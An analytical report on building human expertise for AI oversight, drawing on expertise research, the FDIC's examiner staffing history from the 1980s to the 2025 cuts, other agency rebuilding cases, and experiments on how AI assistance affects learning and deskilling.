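People often say that expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours. Ericsson wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need at least that much intense training before they win international competitions. Research on chess found that strong players take about a decade to learn the tens of thousands of patterns they recognise at a glance.

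Neither figure measures governance work, and neither is very stable even in its own field. In a study of chess players in Buenos Aires, the practice needed to become a master ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, or about three to twenty-four years at 1,000 hours a year. Ericsson and Harwell deny that any number is magical, and put the practice needed to win an international piano competition nearer to 25,000 hours. A compliance officer may need far less, because she does not have to be among the best in the world. But she also lacks the immediate feedback a pianist gets from hearing each wrong note.

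### Regular environments and prompt feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that people need two conditions to develop trustworthy intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

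Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, because the signs of infection are real and the nurses soon learn whether they judged them correctly. Some could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood test showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the market price already reflects any public information that would help them. Experience makes them more confident but not more accurate.

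Auditors fall in between. Kahneman and Klein describe them as good at some tasks and weak at others, and suggest that an auditor who is expert with "hard" data, such as unpaid invoices, may do much worse with signs of fraud. This example is weak evidence because it comes from a personal communication from another researcher. It does fit the two conditions, since a junior auditor can find out within a day whether an invoice exists but may never learn that she missed a fraud.

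Some AI oversight tasks let people check their judgements easily. A junior evaluator reviewing whether an automatic scorer has marked a transcript correctly can ask a colleague to read it too, and have an answer within the hour. A privacy analyst can compare her form with the data the system uses. Both could become good at these tasks fairly quickly. Harder decisions, such as whether a developer's safety tests would have caught a dangerous ability, offer almost no such feedback.

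One difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Suppose one AI system in 200 has a serious hidden fault and an auditor reviews 15 systems a year. An auditor hired in 2027 would have reviewed 195 systems by 2040. About 38 per cent of auditors with those thirteen years' experience (0.995¹⁹⁵) would never have reviewed a system with such a fault, and some of the others would have reviewed one without noticing the fault.

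Feedback on the rest can be late or misleading. When a bank's software rejects a loan applicant and the compliance officer approves the rejection, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The officer hears no complaint and may conclude she was right. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, because he infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

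AI systems also change while people are learning about them. At the pace the AI Futures Project estimates, the length of task that AI can complete grows by a factor of 40 to 64 in the two years the NRC takes to train an inspector. Cues about how a model fails may be out of date by the time training ends, but the cues that a product team has left an awkward test out of its report will probably be much the same in 2040 as in 2027.

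Where cues are weak, simple statistical rules often do better than experts because they apply the same cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formal rules were more accurate in 63, experts in 8, and neither in the remaining 65. Such rules need many similar past cases, a clear measure of success and conditions that will not soon make them obsolete. The hard part of AI oversight lacks all three, so these findings do not show that it should rely on checklists and scoring formulas instead of senior judgement.

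### Years of experience or corrected cases

One can read this evidence as reassuring. If specific knowledge predicts accuracy better than years of experience do, and long careers sometimes add little, then a missing cohort does less harm than a count of experienced staff suggests. An employer could identify what overseers need to know and teach it in a few years. The work with nurses offers some support, because researchers interviewed them about particular cases, identified the signs they had noticed, and wrote a programme to teach those signs to new nurses. But this reading also implies that some of today's senior overseers would be less capable than their titles suggest, and that a profession with no missing cohort could still be bad at its job.

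A more worrying reading is that good judgement needs guided practice, and that ordinary junior jobs never supplied much of it. Juniors would then learn more from the few minutes in which a manager explains a mistake than from the hours of work around them. If AI takes over the files on which juniors make those mistakes, counting the lost hours would understate the loss.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence on auditors partly supports both. It supports the point that years are a poor measure more strongly than the claim that judgement forms quickly. The number of corrected cases would be a better measure, provided that the person correcting them knows the answer. In much AI oversight, the outcome will not be known for years, so the junior relies on her manager's comments instead and learns to agree with him. If he has never found out which of his own decisions were wrong, she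 will learn his mistakes along with his skill, and thirteen years with him may only make her more confident in those mistakes.

### A study that would measure the time to competence

To measure how long people take to become competent at AI oversight, researchers could give the same 60 case files to perhaps 400 auditors, evaluators and compliance staff with between zero and fifteen years' experience. Half the files would contain a fault, either planted by the researchers or revealed by a real incident. Participants would work without AI assistance and mark each file as sound or faulty, so that nobody could score well by marking everything faulty.

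Besides recording years of experience, the researchers would ask each person how many reviews they had done, of what kind, how often a senior colleague had corrected them and how often they had learned the real outcome. They would also test reasoning ability, as Bonner and Lewis's result suggests they should. With 30 faulty files, one person's detection rate would be uncertain by up to about 18 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise for licensing individuals but good enough for comparing groups.

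A single round of tests would not be enough, because weaker people may have left before reaching fifteen years' experience. The researchers would therefore have to test the newcomers again every year, including those who changed jobs. Some files should stay the same in difficulty and subject while others follow the latest systems, so that the researchers can tell how much people learn and how much of their knowledge goes out of date. The time to competence would be how long it took half the newcomers to find as many faults as the typical person whom employers already trust to work alone.

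The study could include an experiment in which all newcomers review the same number of extra files, but a randomly chosen half receive prompt corrections based on the known answers. If the corrected group improved much faster, lack of feedback would be a bigger obstacle than lack of years of experience. The researchers could also vary whether people learn the main categories of fault before or after they see the cases, a question Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) examined with auditors.

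If the study began in 2027, the first comparison across experience levels could be ready in 2028, and five years of results on the newcomers in 2032. If competence turned out to take ten years, the 2032 results would come too late to change hiring for 2040, because those recruits would have had to start by 2030. There would still be time to hire and train people for the second half of the 2040s.

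## What happened when oversight agencies stopped hiring juniors

Several US agencies have already cut junior hiring or suddenly lost much of their staff. The best-documented case is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many of the banks that hold them. Its examiners visit banks, read loan files, test controls and rate how safe each bank is. The job resembles AI auditing because both involve an outsider checking controls that a company says are working, often before anything has gone wrong.

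### Training a bank examiner

FDIC trainees work towards a commission, which qualifies them to lead examinations. *The FDIC's Corporate Employee Program* (2009), a report by the agency's inspector general, puts the time at three to four years. Axios' *Watchdog warns DOGE cuts threaten financial system* (2025) gives three years, and Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* gives four, at a cost of about $400,000 per examiner. All of these exceed the two years that the US nuclear regulator allows its inspectors. Trainees learn on small community banks, so a newly commissioned examiner still needs more experience before leading the supervision of a large one.

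The FDIC rebuilt its examiner force in the late 1980s, during an earlier banking crisis. According to FDIC (1989), a statement by its chairman, it had 1,993 field examiners, up from about 1,500 in 1985. To grow that much, it had to hire about 1,000 trainees, because 12 per cent of the force left each year. If it hired them at an even pace, about two-fifths of its examiners in 1989 had less than four years' experience. Trainees learned on the job under senior examiners, and the FDIC said at about the same time that it could take on more trainees because its senior group had become large and experienced enough to teach them.

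### The smaller workforce of 2008

After that crisis the FDIC tried to make examinations less of a burden on healthy banks. In 2002 it set a target to cut the average time spent examining small, sound banks by 20 per cent, and later asked for a further 10 to 20 per cent. It ranked its offices on how much time they saved. According to *Crisis and Response*, the FDIC's history of 2008 to 2013, such changes led to a significantly smaller supervision workforce. Meanwhile the assets of insured banks grew from $5 trillion in 1994 to $11.9 trillion in 2006.

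The evidence that a hiring stop in the 1990s contributed to this is weak. FDIC OIG's *Division of Supervision and Consumer Protection’s Process for Identifying Current and Future* (2005) cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as saying that agencies downsized in the early 1990s without thinking enough about the consequences. It also reports that more than 20 per cent of the FDIC's permanent staff would become eligible to retire within five years. That share is consistent with having hired few young people, but it is not very unusual, because about 17 per cent of staff would reach retirement in any five-year period at an agency that hired steadily and where everyone stayed for thirty years.

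Congress had tried to prevent understaffing. A 1991 law required the banking agencies to examine most banks every year and to keep enough well-trained staff to do so. But an agency can meet such a requirement with fewer people by shortening each examination. The EU AI Act's requirement that notifying authorities have enough competent staff has the same weakness.

Only 50 banks were on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of 2006, but nearly 1,800 spent time on it between 2008 and early 2017. The clearest harm the FDIC documents from its reduced staffing is that its ratings lagged behind banks' actual condition until the third quarter of 2009. The delay matters because ratings help determine what a bank pays for deposit insurance and when the agency orders it to change its practices. But the crisis moved so fast that even a fully staffed agency would probably have fallen behind, and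 the FDIC's history doesn't separate the two causes.

The FDIC resumed hiring juniors about three years before the worst of the crisis, too late for most of the recruits to lead examinations when the crisis began. Its new entry-level programme took its first class in June 2005 and had recruited over 400 people by August 2008, of whom four had earned an examiner's commission. Most of the others had not been there long enough. The agency expected 30 to qualify in 2008 and 60 in 2009.

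The recruits were still useful, and about 83 per cent of those with a certificate in handling depositors' claims had helped to close failed banks. But the crisis interrupted their training. The FDIC reduced the time examiners spent on courses, and in June 2008 it cut the number of additional certificates a trainee needed from two to one.

Experienced people did more to fill the gap. By 2010 the FDIC had 494 temporary employees working on examinations, more than three-quarters of them loan review specialists. Some were retired FDIC staff, and a few of those helped train juniors. *Crisis and Response* also credits examiners who had been doing the job since the 1970s or 1980s. Anyone left from the thousand trainees of 1985 to 1989 would have had about twenty years' experience by then.

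This makes the FDIC in 2008 better evidence for the value of hiring juniors than for the harm of stopping. Some recruits from one crisis became seniors who dealt with the next, though it is hard to say how many. At a constant turnover of 12 per cent a year, fewer than 80 of the thousand would have remained after twenty years, but established employees usually leave less often than beginners.

Long experience did not help the FDIC foresee the crisis. Many observers thought a national fall in property prices was very unlikely because earlier falls had been regional. When examiners pointed out weak controls, the agency often left a bank's rating unchanged until the bank's finances deteriorated. Having more senior examiners might not have changed this, since the existing examiners had already noticed the problems.

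### Signature Bank

Signature Bank of New York failed on 12 March 2023. FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) gives an estimated loss to the deposit insurance fund of about $2.4 billion. The agency's own review, FDIC (2023), concludes that the root cause was poor management and that the bank could not survive the rush of withdrawals after Silicon Valley Bank's failure two days earlier. It also concludes that vacancies and inadequate skills on the examination team delayed the discovery of Signature's weaknesses.

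The team had three authorised posts in 2017, five from 2018 and seven in 2022. It was short of at least one person 60 per cent of the time, and 17 people worked on it in just over six years. When the lead examiner's contract ended in late 2021, the FDIC advertised the post twice and found no qualified applicant. A supervisor then did the job on top of his own for much of 2022.

The shortage went well beyond one bank. From 2020, an average of 40 per cent of the New York office's 61 large-bank examiner posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC had juniors, but many of its field examiners were not yet commissioned and could not help with a large bank. Temporary staff were a poor substitute too, because it takes at least six months to get to know a bank of that size, and the permanent examiners had to spend time helping them learn it.

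In 2022 the office assigned experienced staff to review how Signature's board and managers ran the bank. They found fundamental weaknesses, which officials believed earlier teams had probably missed. Of these cases, this is the closest to a direct comparison, because a more experienced team reviewed the same bank and found more. But Signature had more than doubled in size during 2020 and 2021, so some weaknesses may have been new, and the officials gave their opinion after the bank had failed. The earlier examiners had also noticed a good deal, and had rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as needing improvement since 2019.

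The better findings had no effect. The experienced examiners told Signature's managers about them in May 2022, but the FDIC didn't send its formal letter until January 2023. The bank's reply on the most serious points was due on 9 March, three days before it failed. The delay was due partly to a staffing problem and partly to the office's habit of finishing one year's report before releasing the next year's reviews.

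FDIC officials cited New York's living costs, better pay elsewhere, the pandemic, and easier jobs at the same grade inside the agency as reasons for the shortage. Nobody at the FDIC blamed a hiring stop. FEDweek reports that 9.5 per cent of FDIC staff left in 2021 and 8.5 per cent in 2022, compared with 6 to 7 per cent before the pandemic, and that new examiners left at above-average rates. The Signature case therefore shows what can happen when an oversight agency runs short of mid-career staff, but it is not evidence that low junior hiring caused the shortage.

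The agency responded by raising pay, adding deputy posts to support lead examiners, and seeking permission to bring back retired examiners to train newer ones. The FDIC OIG recommended that the agency rethink how it attracts, keeps and allocates staff, and still lists that recommendation as open.

### The cuts of 2025

The next cut removed both beginners and experienced staff. In early 2025, as the Trump administration froze federal hiring, the FDIC withdrew over 200 job offers to bank examiners, according to Orrick's *FDIC OIG responds to senators’ letter on FDIC bank examiners* (2025). It also dismissed about 160 probationary staff, Axios reported in March.

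Many of the others left through buyouts and early retirements. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026) reports that the FDIC's total staff fell about 20 per cent in a year, from more than 6,300 employees to just over 5,000. The division that handles failed banks lost 22 per cent of its staff, and 28 per cent of those who stayed could retire in 2026. Banking Dive (2026) counts 797 people across the agency who were eligible to retire by mid-February.

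FDIC OIG's *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts* (2025) reports that the inspector general suspended a review of succession planning, begun in October 2024, because the workforce was changing too quickly. It also describes a presidential directive to plan for one new hire for every four employees who leave. If the FDIC followed that ratio while 8.5 per cent of its staff left each year, it would shrink by a further 23 per cent in four years.

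The withdrawn offers alone will do limited damage to the workforce of the 2040s. If 8.5 per cent of those 200 recruits had left each year, about 140 would have remained when they qualified after four years, and about 53 in 2040. The loss of a single class therefore matters less to the agency over time. But some of those who left would have used their training in banks' compliance departments, so the loss extends beyond the agency.

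It is too early to look for harm, because the people who lost their offers would not have qualified until 2028 or 2029. The inspector general has warned that the FDIC may struggle to examine banks and handle failures, but says the full effect is unknown. The agency is also reducing its workload by doing fewer targeted reviews at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. As in 2002, the numbers of examiners and examinations will fall together, which makes a shortage hard to see in the agency's own workload figures.

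The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, also wants examiners to focus on core financial risks instead of completing checklists. A commentator told Banking Dive that an inexperienced examiner can work through a checklist well, but going beyond it takes some knowledge and experience. If so, the agency is losing experienced staff while making the job depend more on them.

### Defence buyers and air traffic controllers

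After the Cold War, the US Defense Department cut the staff of the organisations that buy its weapons and services by about half, by a broad count that includes many support staff. Their workload rose again with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. By the late 2000s the department had many people close to retirement and too few in mid-career to replace them. Congress created a fund in 2008 to recruit and train acquisition staff, and in April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a plan to add 20,000 by 2015.

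The department planned to fill only 9,000 of the 20,000 jobs with new hires and to take the other 11,000 back from contractors. It reached its target roughly on time, but someone it hired as a beginner in 2010 still had only five years' experience in 2015. Total staff numbers therefore recovered well before the number with ten or fifteen years' experience could. Outsourcing and the growth in war spending also affected the department's need for staff, so one cannot attribute all its later difficulties to the cuts of the 1990s.

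Air traffic control is a different kind of case because the shortage began with a mass dismissal. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 controllers, well over half of the workforce, for going on strike. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military personnel kept the system running, while the government limited flights. The Federal Aviation Administration trained thousands of beginners, but in the late 1980s it still had fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike. The government did not lift its general ban on rehiring the strikers until 1993.

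That rebuilding also led to a wave of retirements decades later. Federal controllers can retire after 25 years and must normally stop at 56, so the large classes of the early 1980s began to reach retirement together in about 2007. An AI regulator that stops hiring for eight years and then recruits eight years' worth of beginners at once would face a similar wave in the 2070s.

A shortage of air traffic controllers is also easier to notice than a shortage of bank examiners. With too few controllers, planes wait on the ground and passengers complain. When the FDIC's New York office ran short of examiners in 2022, it cancelled, postponed or narrowed reviews, and the banks carried on as usual. AI oversight is closer to bank examination in this respect, because a company can usually keep running an AI system that nobody has checked properly. A law that forbids release until an auditor has signed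 off would make the shortage visible, but it would also pressure the auditor to sign.

### Why lost seniors take longer to replace

An agency that stops hiring juniors doesn't face a shortage until the missing recruits would have become qualified. When it loses experienced staff, it loses their work immediately and some of its ability to train replacements.

Suppose an agency has 300 experienced auditors and 10 per cent of them leave each year. Each trainee needs three years of teaching by two experienced auditors. The agency normally recruits 30 trainees a year, which keeps the number of experienced auditors at 300.

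If the agency hires nobody for three years and then recruits as many trainees as it can teach, the number of experienced auditors falls to about 219 in the fifth year and returns to 300 around the tenth. If it instead loses half of its 300 experienced auditors at once, the remaining 150 can teach only half as many trainees as before, and the agency needs about thirteen years to recover, even though it never stops hiring.

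In general, an agency can replace at most *r*/*T* of its experienced staff each year, where *r* is the number of trainees each experienced employee can teach at once and *T* is the length of training in years. The FDIC said in the 1980s that it had no official policy of keeping to one trainee for every five experienced examiners. At that ratio, with three years of training, the FDIC would have replaced only 6.7 per cent of its experienced staff a year, while 12 per cent of examiners were leaving.

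The rule is discouraging if judgement takes much longer than three years to form. In the example, if training took ten years, the 300 auditors could replace only 5 per cent of their number a year, so the agency would shrink even if it hired as many people as it could teach. In practice, the agency would let people work alone long before their judgement had fully formed, as the FDIC does when it starts examiners on small banks. An AI audit firm could likewise give newer auditors the simpler systems, provided somebody can tell in advance which systems are simple.

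### How the agencies recovered

| Episode | What the agency lost | How it refilled the ranks | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, 1985–1989 | Not a sudden loss; it needed more examiners | About 1,000 trainees | About four years to gain 493 examiners |
| FDIC, 2002–2010 | Examination hours, then staff | Trainees from 2005; retirees and temporary specialists in the crisis | Ratings caught up by late 2009 |
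| Defence acquisition, 1990s–2015 | About half its staff, by a broad count | New hires and former contractor jobs | About six years from the 2009 plan, longer for experience |
| Air traffic control, from 1981 | Over 11,000 controllers | Trainees, with supervisors and military staff in the meantime | Not complete by the late 1980s |
| FDIC, from 2025 | About 1,300 staff and over 200 recruits | Nothing comparable yet | Unknown |

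Every agency that rebuilt its workforce relied heavily on beginners, who took a long time to train fully. The FDIC and the Defense Department also brought in people with relevant experience. That was faster, but it worked because other employers, or the agency itself in earlier decades, had trained them.

The FDIC also tried lateral entry from within the agency. By August 2008, 52 employees had transferred from other departments to train as examiners, and 11 of them had earned commissions, compared with four of the 400 new recruits. The transferred staff may have learned faster because they knew the agency, or they may have started earlier on average. Their transfers left gaps in the jobs they came from.

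The FDIC continued to treat the examiner's commission as a demanding qualification, but it lowered standards elsewhere by shortening examinations, dropping a certificate and cancelling reviews. An outsider who looked only at the qualifications of commissioned examiners would have missed these changes. Contractors mattered most in defence. The FDIC's review of Signature suggests using contractors for support work so that examiners can concentrate on decisions that only the government should make.

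### What carries over to AI oversight

The most useful finding for AI oversight is how long recovery takes. In these cases, once an organisation had noticed the problem and had the money to fix it, the first recruits took at least three or four years to qualify, and refilling the middle ranks often took closer to ten. If governments noticed a shortage of AI overseers in 2035 and responded at once, they could probably repair much of it by 2045, but they would be much less likely to do so if they noticed it only in 2043.

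That estimate may be too optimistic, because the work in these cases stayed familiar. An examiner who retired in 2003 could come back in 2009 and still read a loan file. Knowledge of how AI systems fail goes out of date quickly, so retired AI auditors would be a less useful reserve in 2045.

All of these agencies also still had senior staff who could train new hires, whereas AI governance has to recruit many of its senior staff from audit, law and privacy. The FDIC could decide to recruit again in 2005, and Congress could pay the Defense Department to do so. No single employer could reverse a fall in junior hiring across all of those fields, especially while software stays cheaper than junior staff.

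Timing is also a problem because a regulator has to notice the shortage before it can respond. When a bank's failure causes a large enough loss to the insurance fund, US law requires the inspector general to investigate and publish a report. Without such investigations, the public would know far less about how Signature's supervision was staffed. Legislators could require a similar report after a serious AI failure, covering who had checked the system, how much experience they had, and how many posts on their team were vacant.

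None of these histories has a comparison group, so we cannot tell from them how much of the harm the staffing caused. Researchers could learn more from the FDIC's records, because its teams for large banks had very different vacancy rates. At seven of the thirteen large banks that the New York office supervised continuously, vacant posts accounted for more than a third of the planned examination hours for 2023. Researchers could check whether understaffed teams were slower to downgrade banks that later got into trouble, after allowing for each bank's size and growth. They could then check whether less experienced teams of the same size were slower too, which matters most for AI oversight.

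## Experiments on learning a skill while AI does the work

The bank examiners the FDIC recruited from 2005 onward learned the job partly by reading loan files. A trainee who joins in 2027 may have an AI assistant that reads each file first and drafts the findings. Whether she becomes a capable examiner depends on how much she learns from work that AI has partly done for her.

A junior employee who lets AI do the work might never learn the skill. Her supervisor, who trained before generative AI, might lose a skill he already has. His problem is probably easier to fix, because relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time. It also matters less for the late 2040s, when people who trained before generative AI will be close to retirement.

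### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what a piece of code did and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

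The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

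The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which are most like an overseer's work. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided programmers did better on them because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Four of the 26 unaided programmers didn't finish the second task.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. They were more like a privacy lawyer who moves into AI governance in mid-career than a graduate in her first job. People who make that move may also learn less if they use AI, since participants with AI learned less about the new library despite their years of programming.

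Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted 24 of the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
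| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions, and those who kept asking AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already struggling.

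The researchers also found it hard to make people work without AI in their early trial runs. In one run, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. Catrinescu's simulated firm produces more seniors by making juniors do some senior work without AI, but a real firm might have to monitor juniors' screens to enforce this.

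### Answers and hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of an AI assistant on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, across about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others with a version that contained input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes.

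KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but then scored 17 per cent lower on a test without AI. Those with the hint version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test. The 17 per cent is a relative fall, smaller than the programmers' fall from 67 to 50, which is about 25 per cent in relative terms.

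The hint version prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not carry over to the test. This is a problem for anyone who supervises juniors, because finished work corresponds to the practice problems. An audit manager looking at finished files could easily conclude that a trainee with AI is learning twice as fast as her predecessors.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. American adults recruited online worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes. One group could get each answer from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. That group solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked without AI throughout.

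That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied the answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers instead excluded participants based on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77). The smaller gap was still statistically significant and is the more reliable estimate.

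In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the unaided group. All of them had done similarly well on the test beforehand, which suggests that asking for answers lowered people's scores. But people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the unaided group, although both had worked without help. So the people who chose each approach must have differed in ways that the short test beforehand did not pick up, such as how hard they were willing to try.

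Two other studies had similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they still did themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a programming study by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was structured to support learning. When they later had to maintain software without AI, 77 per cent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 per cent of the other group.

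### People who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite result with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70 per cent of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group without, which averaged 56.3 per cent. The group with access was still 3.9 points ahead a week later, and also wrote better essays without AI.

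These gains are modest, since the immediate test had five questions and 7.2 points is about a third of a question. But the students showed no sign of the harm that the programmers suffered, perhaps because the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn and based part of their pay on performance. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could, though they mentioned that a quiz would follow. In the student experiment, only 9 per cent of AI users mainly had it do the work for them, and their essays had lost their advantage a week later.

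A junior at an audit firm is probably in a situation more like the programmers' than the students'. Her firm earns money from finished work, so if AI saves her an hour, she is likely to spend it on the next client. The experiment gave all the students the same amount of time to study, so when they saved time on writing, they used it to read and search for information.

Students seem to cut their work short when they can. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares work on mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised, and they later did worse on supervised questions about the same material. The best evidence comes from questions that the learning software had assigned at random, so students were unlikely to be getting harder ones. Other changes in those years could still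 have contributed.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer service agents at a software company. An AI tool suggested replies during online chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled solved about 30 per cent more. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

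A novice who performs well with AI may still know very little, so the researchers looked at how agents performed during outages of the tool, which lasted from minutes to hours. Agents still finished chats faster than they had before the company introduced AI. The gain was slight for those who had used the tool for one month but clear after three months of use, which suggests they had learned something from it.

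The evidence has some large gaps. Outages were rare, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The estimates are also noisy, with a larger apparent gain during outages than when the AI was working. The researchers had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they measured only how long each one took, and shorter chats don't necessarily mean that agents had learned to help people.

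Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely were faster during outages, whereas the programmers who relied on AI most learned least. An agent who sends a suggested reply finds out within minutes how the customer reacts, so she can learn from a suggestion she would never have thought of. The programmers who pasted in the AI's code had little reason to look at it again once it worked. The agents' previous training had also been poor, because managers reviewed a few chats a week and often just told agents to be quicker.

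A privacy analyst who submits an AI-drafted risk assessment gets no such reaction unless a senior colleague reads it carefully. If the colleague also uses AI for the review, the analyst may get no useful feedback. AI suggestions will therefore probably teach juniors best in the parts of oversight where they can quickly see whether a suggestion was right, and those parts were already the easiest to learn.

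### Lawyers and error detection

Law is the feeder occupation with the most relevant trials. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes an experiment in which junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and critique existing drafts, with and without AI, and independent raters score the results. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, apparently the same project, which found that an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not juniors'.

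If that result holds up, it is worrying for the 2040s, because the people who most need to learn did not. A senior lawyer can probably tell which of the AI's sentences are better than her own and why, while a junior sees only that the draft looks professional. Separate scores for the critiques would be especially useful, because finding faults in someone else's draft is much closer to oversight than writing a draft is.

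At the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Schwarcz and colleagues ran a trial with about 100 law students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only to edit their final work, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the group that started with AI did better on later work without it. Using AI first to understand the legal material may have given those students more to reason about. But the law school's Minnesota Law Magazine (2026) acknowledges that the tasks were more structured than much legal work, and a student who can apply a rule correctly may still miss an error in a confidently worded AI draft.

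Studies of other office work have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes report that in an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing access to AI. In one of the follow-up questions in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a boss who has not read the email asks what caused the problem. Shen and Tamkin, however, cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did data science with AI but could not do it as well after losing access.

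None of these trials tested auditors or policy staff. The trials' most direct measure of error detection is the set of debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which concern short pieces of code with definite mistakes. But a developer's safety case can be misleading even if it contains no definite mistakes.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of existing skill

Research on whether experienced people lose skill comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for other patients.

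*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist.

The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the fall could have other causes. The patients whom doctors examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier, or the season or workload may have made a difference. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would explain some of that, because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to have a more ordinary three months next.

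*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. The gap between the first and last rates almost disappeared once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed at 27 to 28 per cent throughout.

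These doctors did not learn from the AI, and they did not clearly lose any skill by using it. The result for the less experienced group is uncertain because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The group had also gained more than a year of ordinary experience by then, so an unchanged rate could hide a small loss if they would normally have improved in that time.

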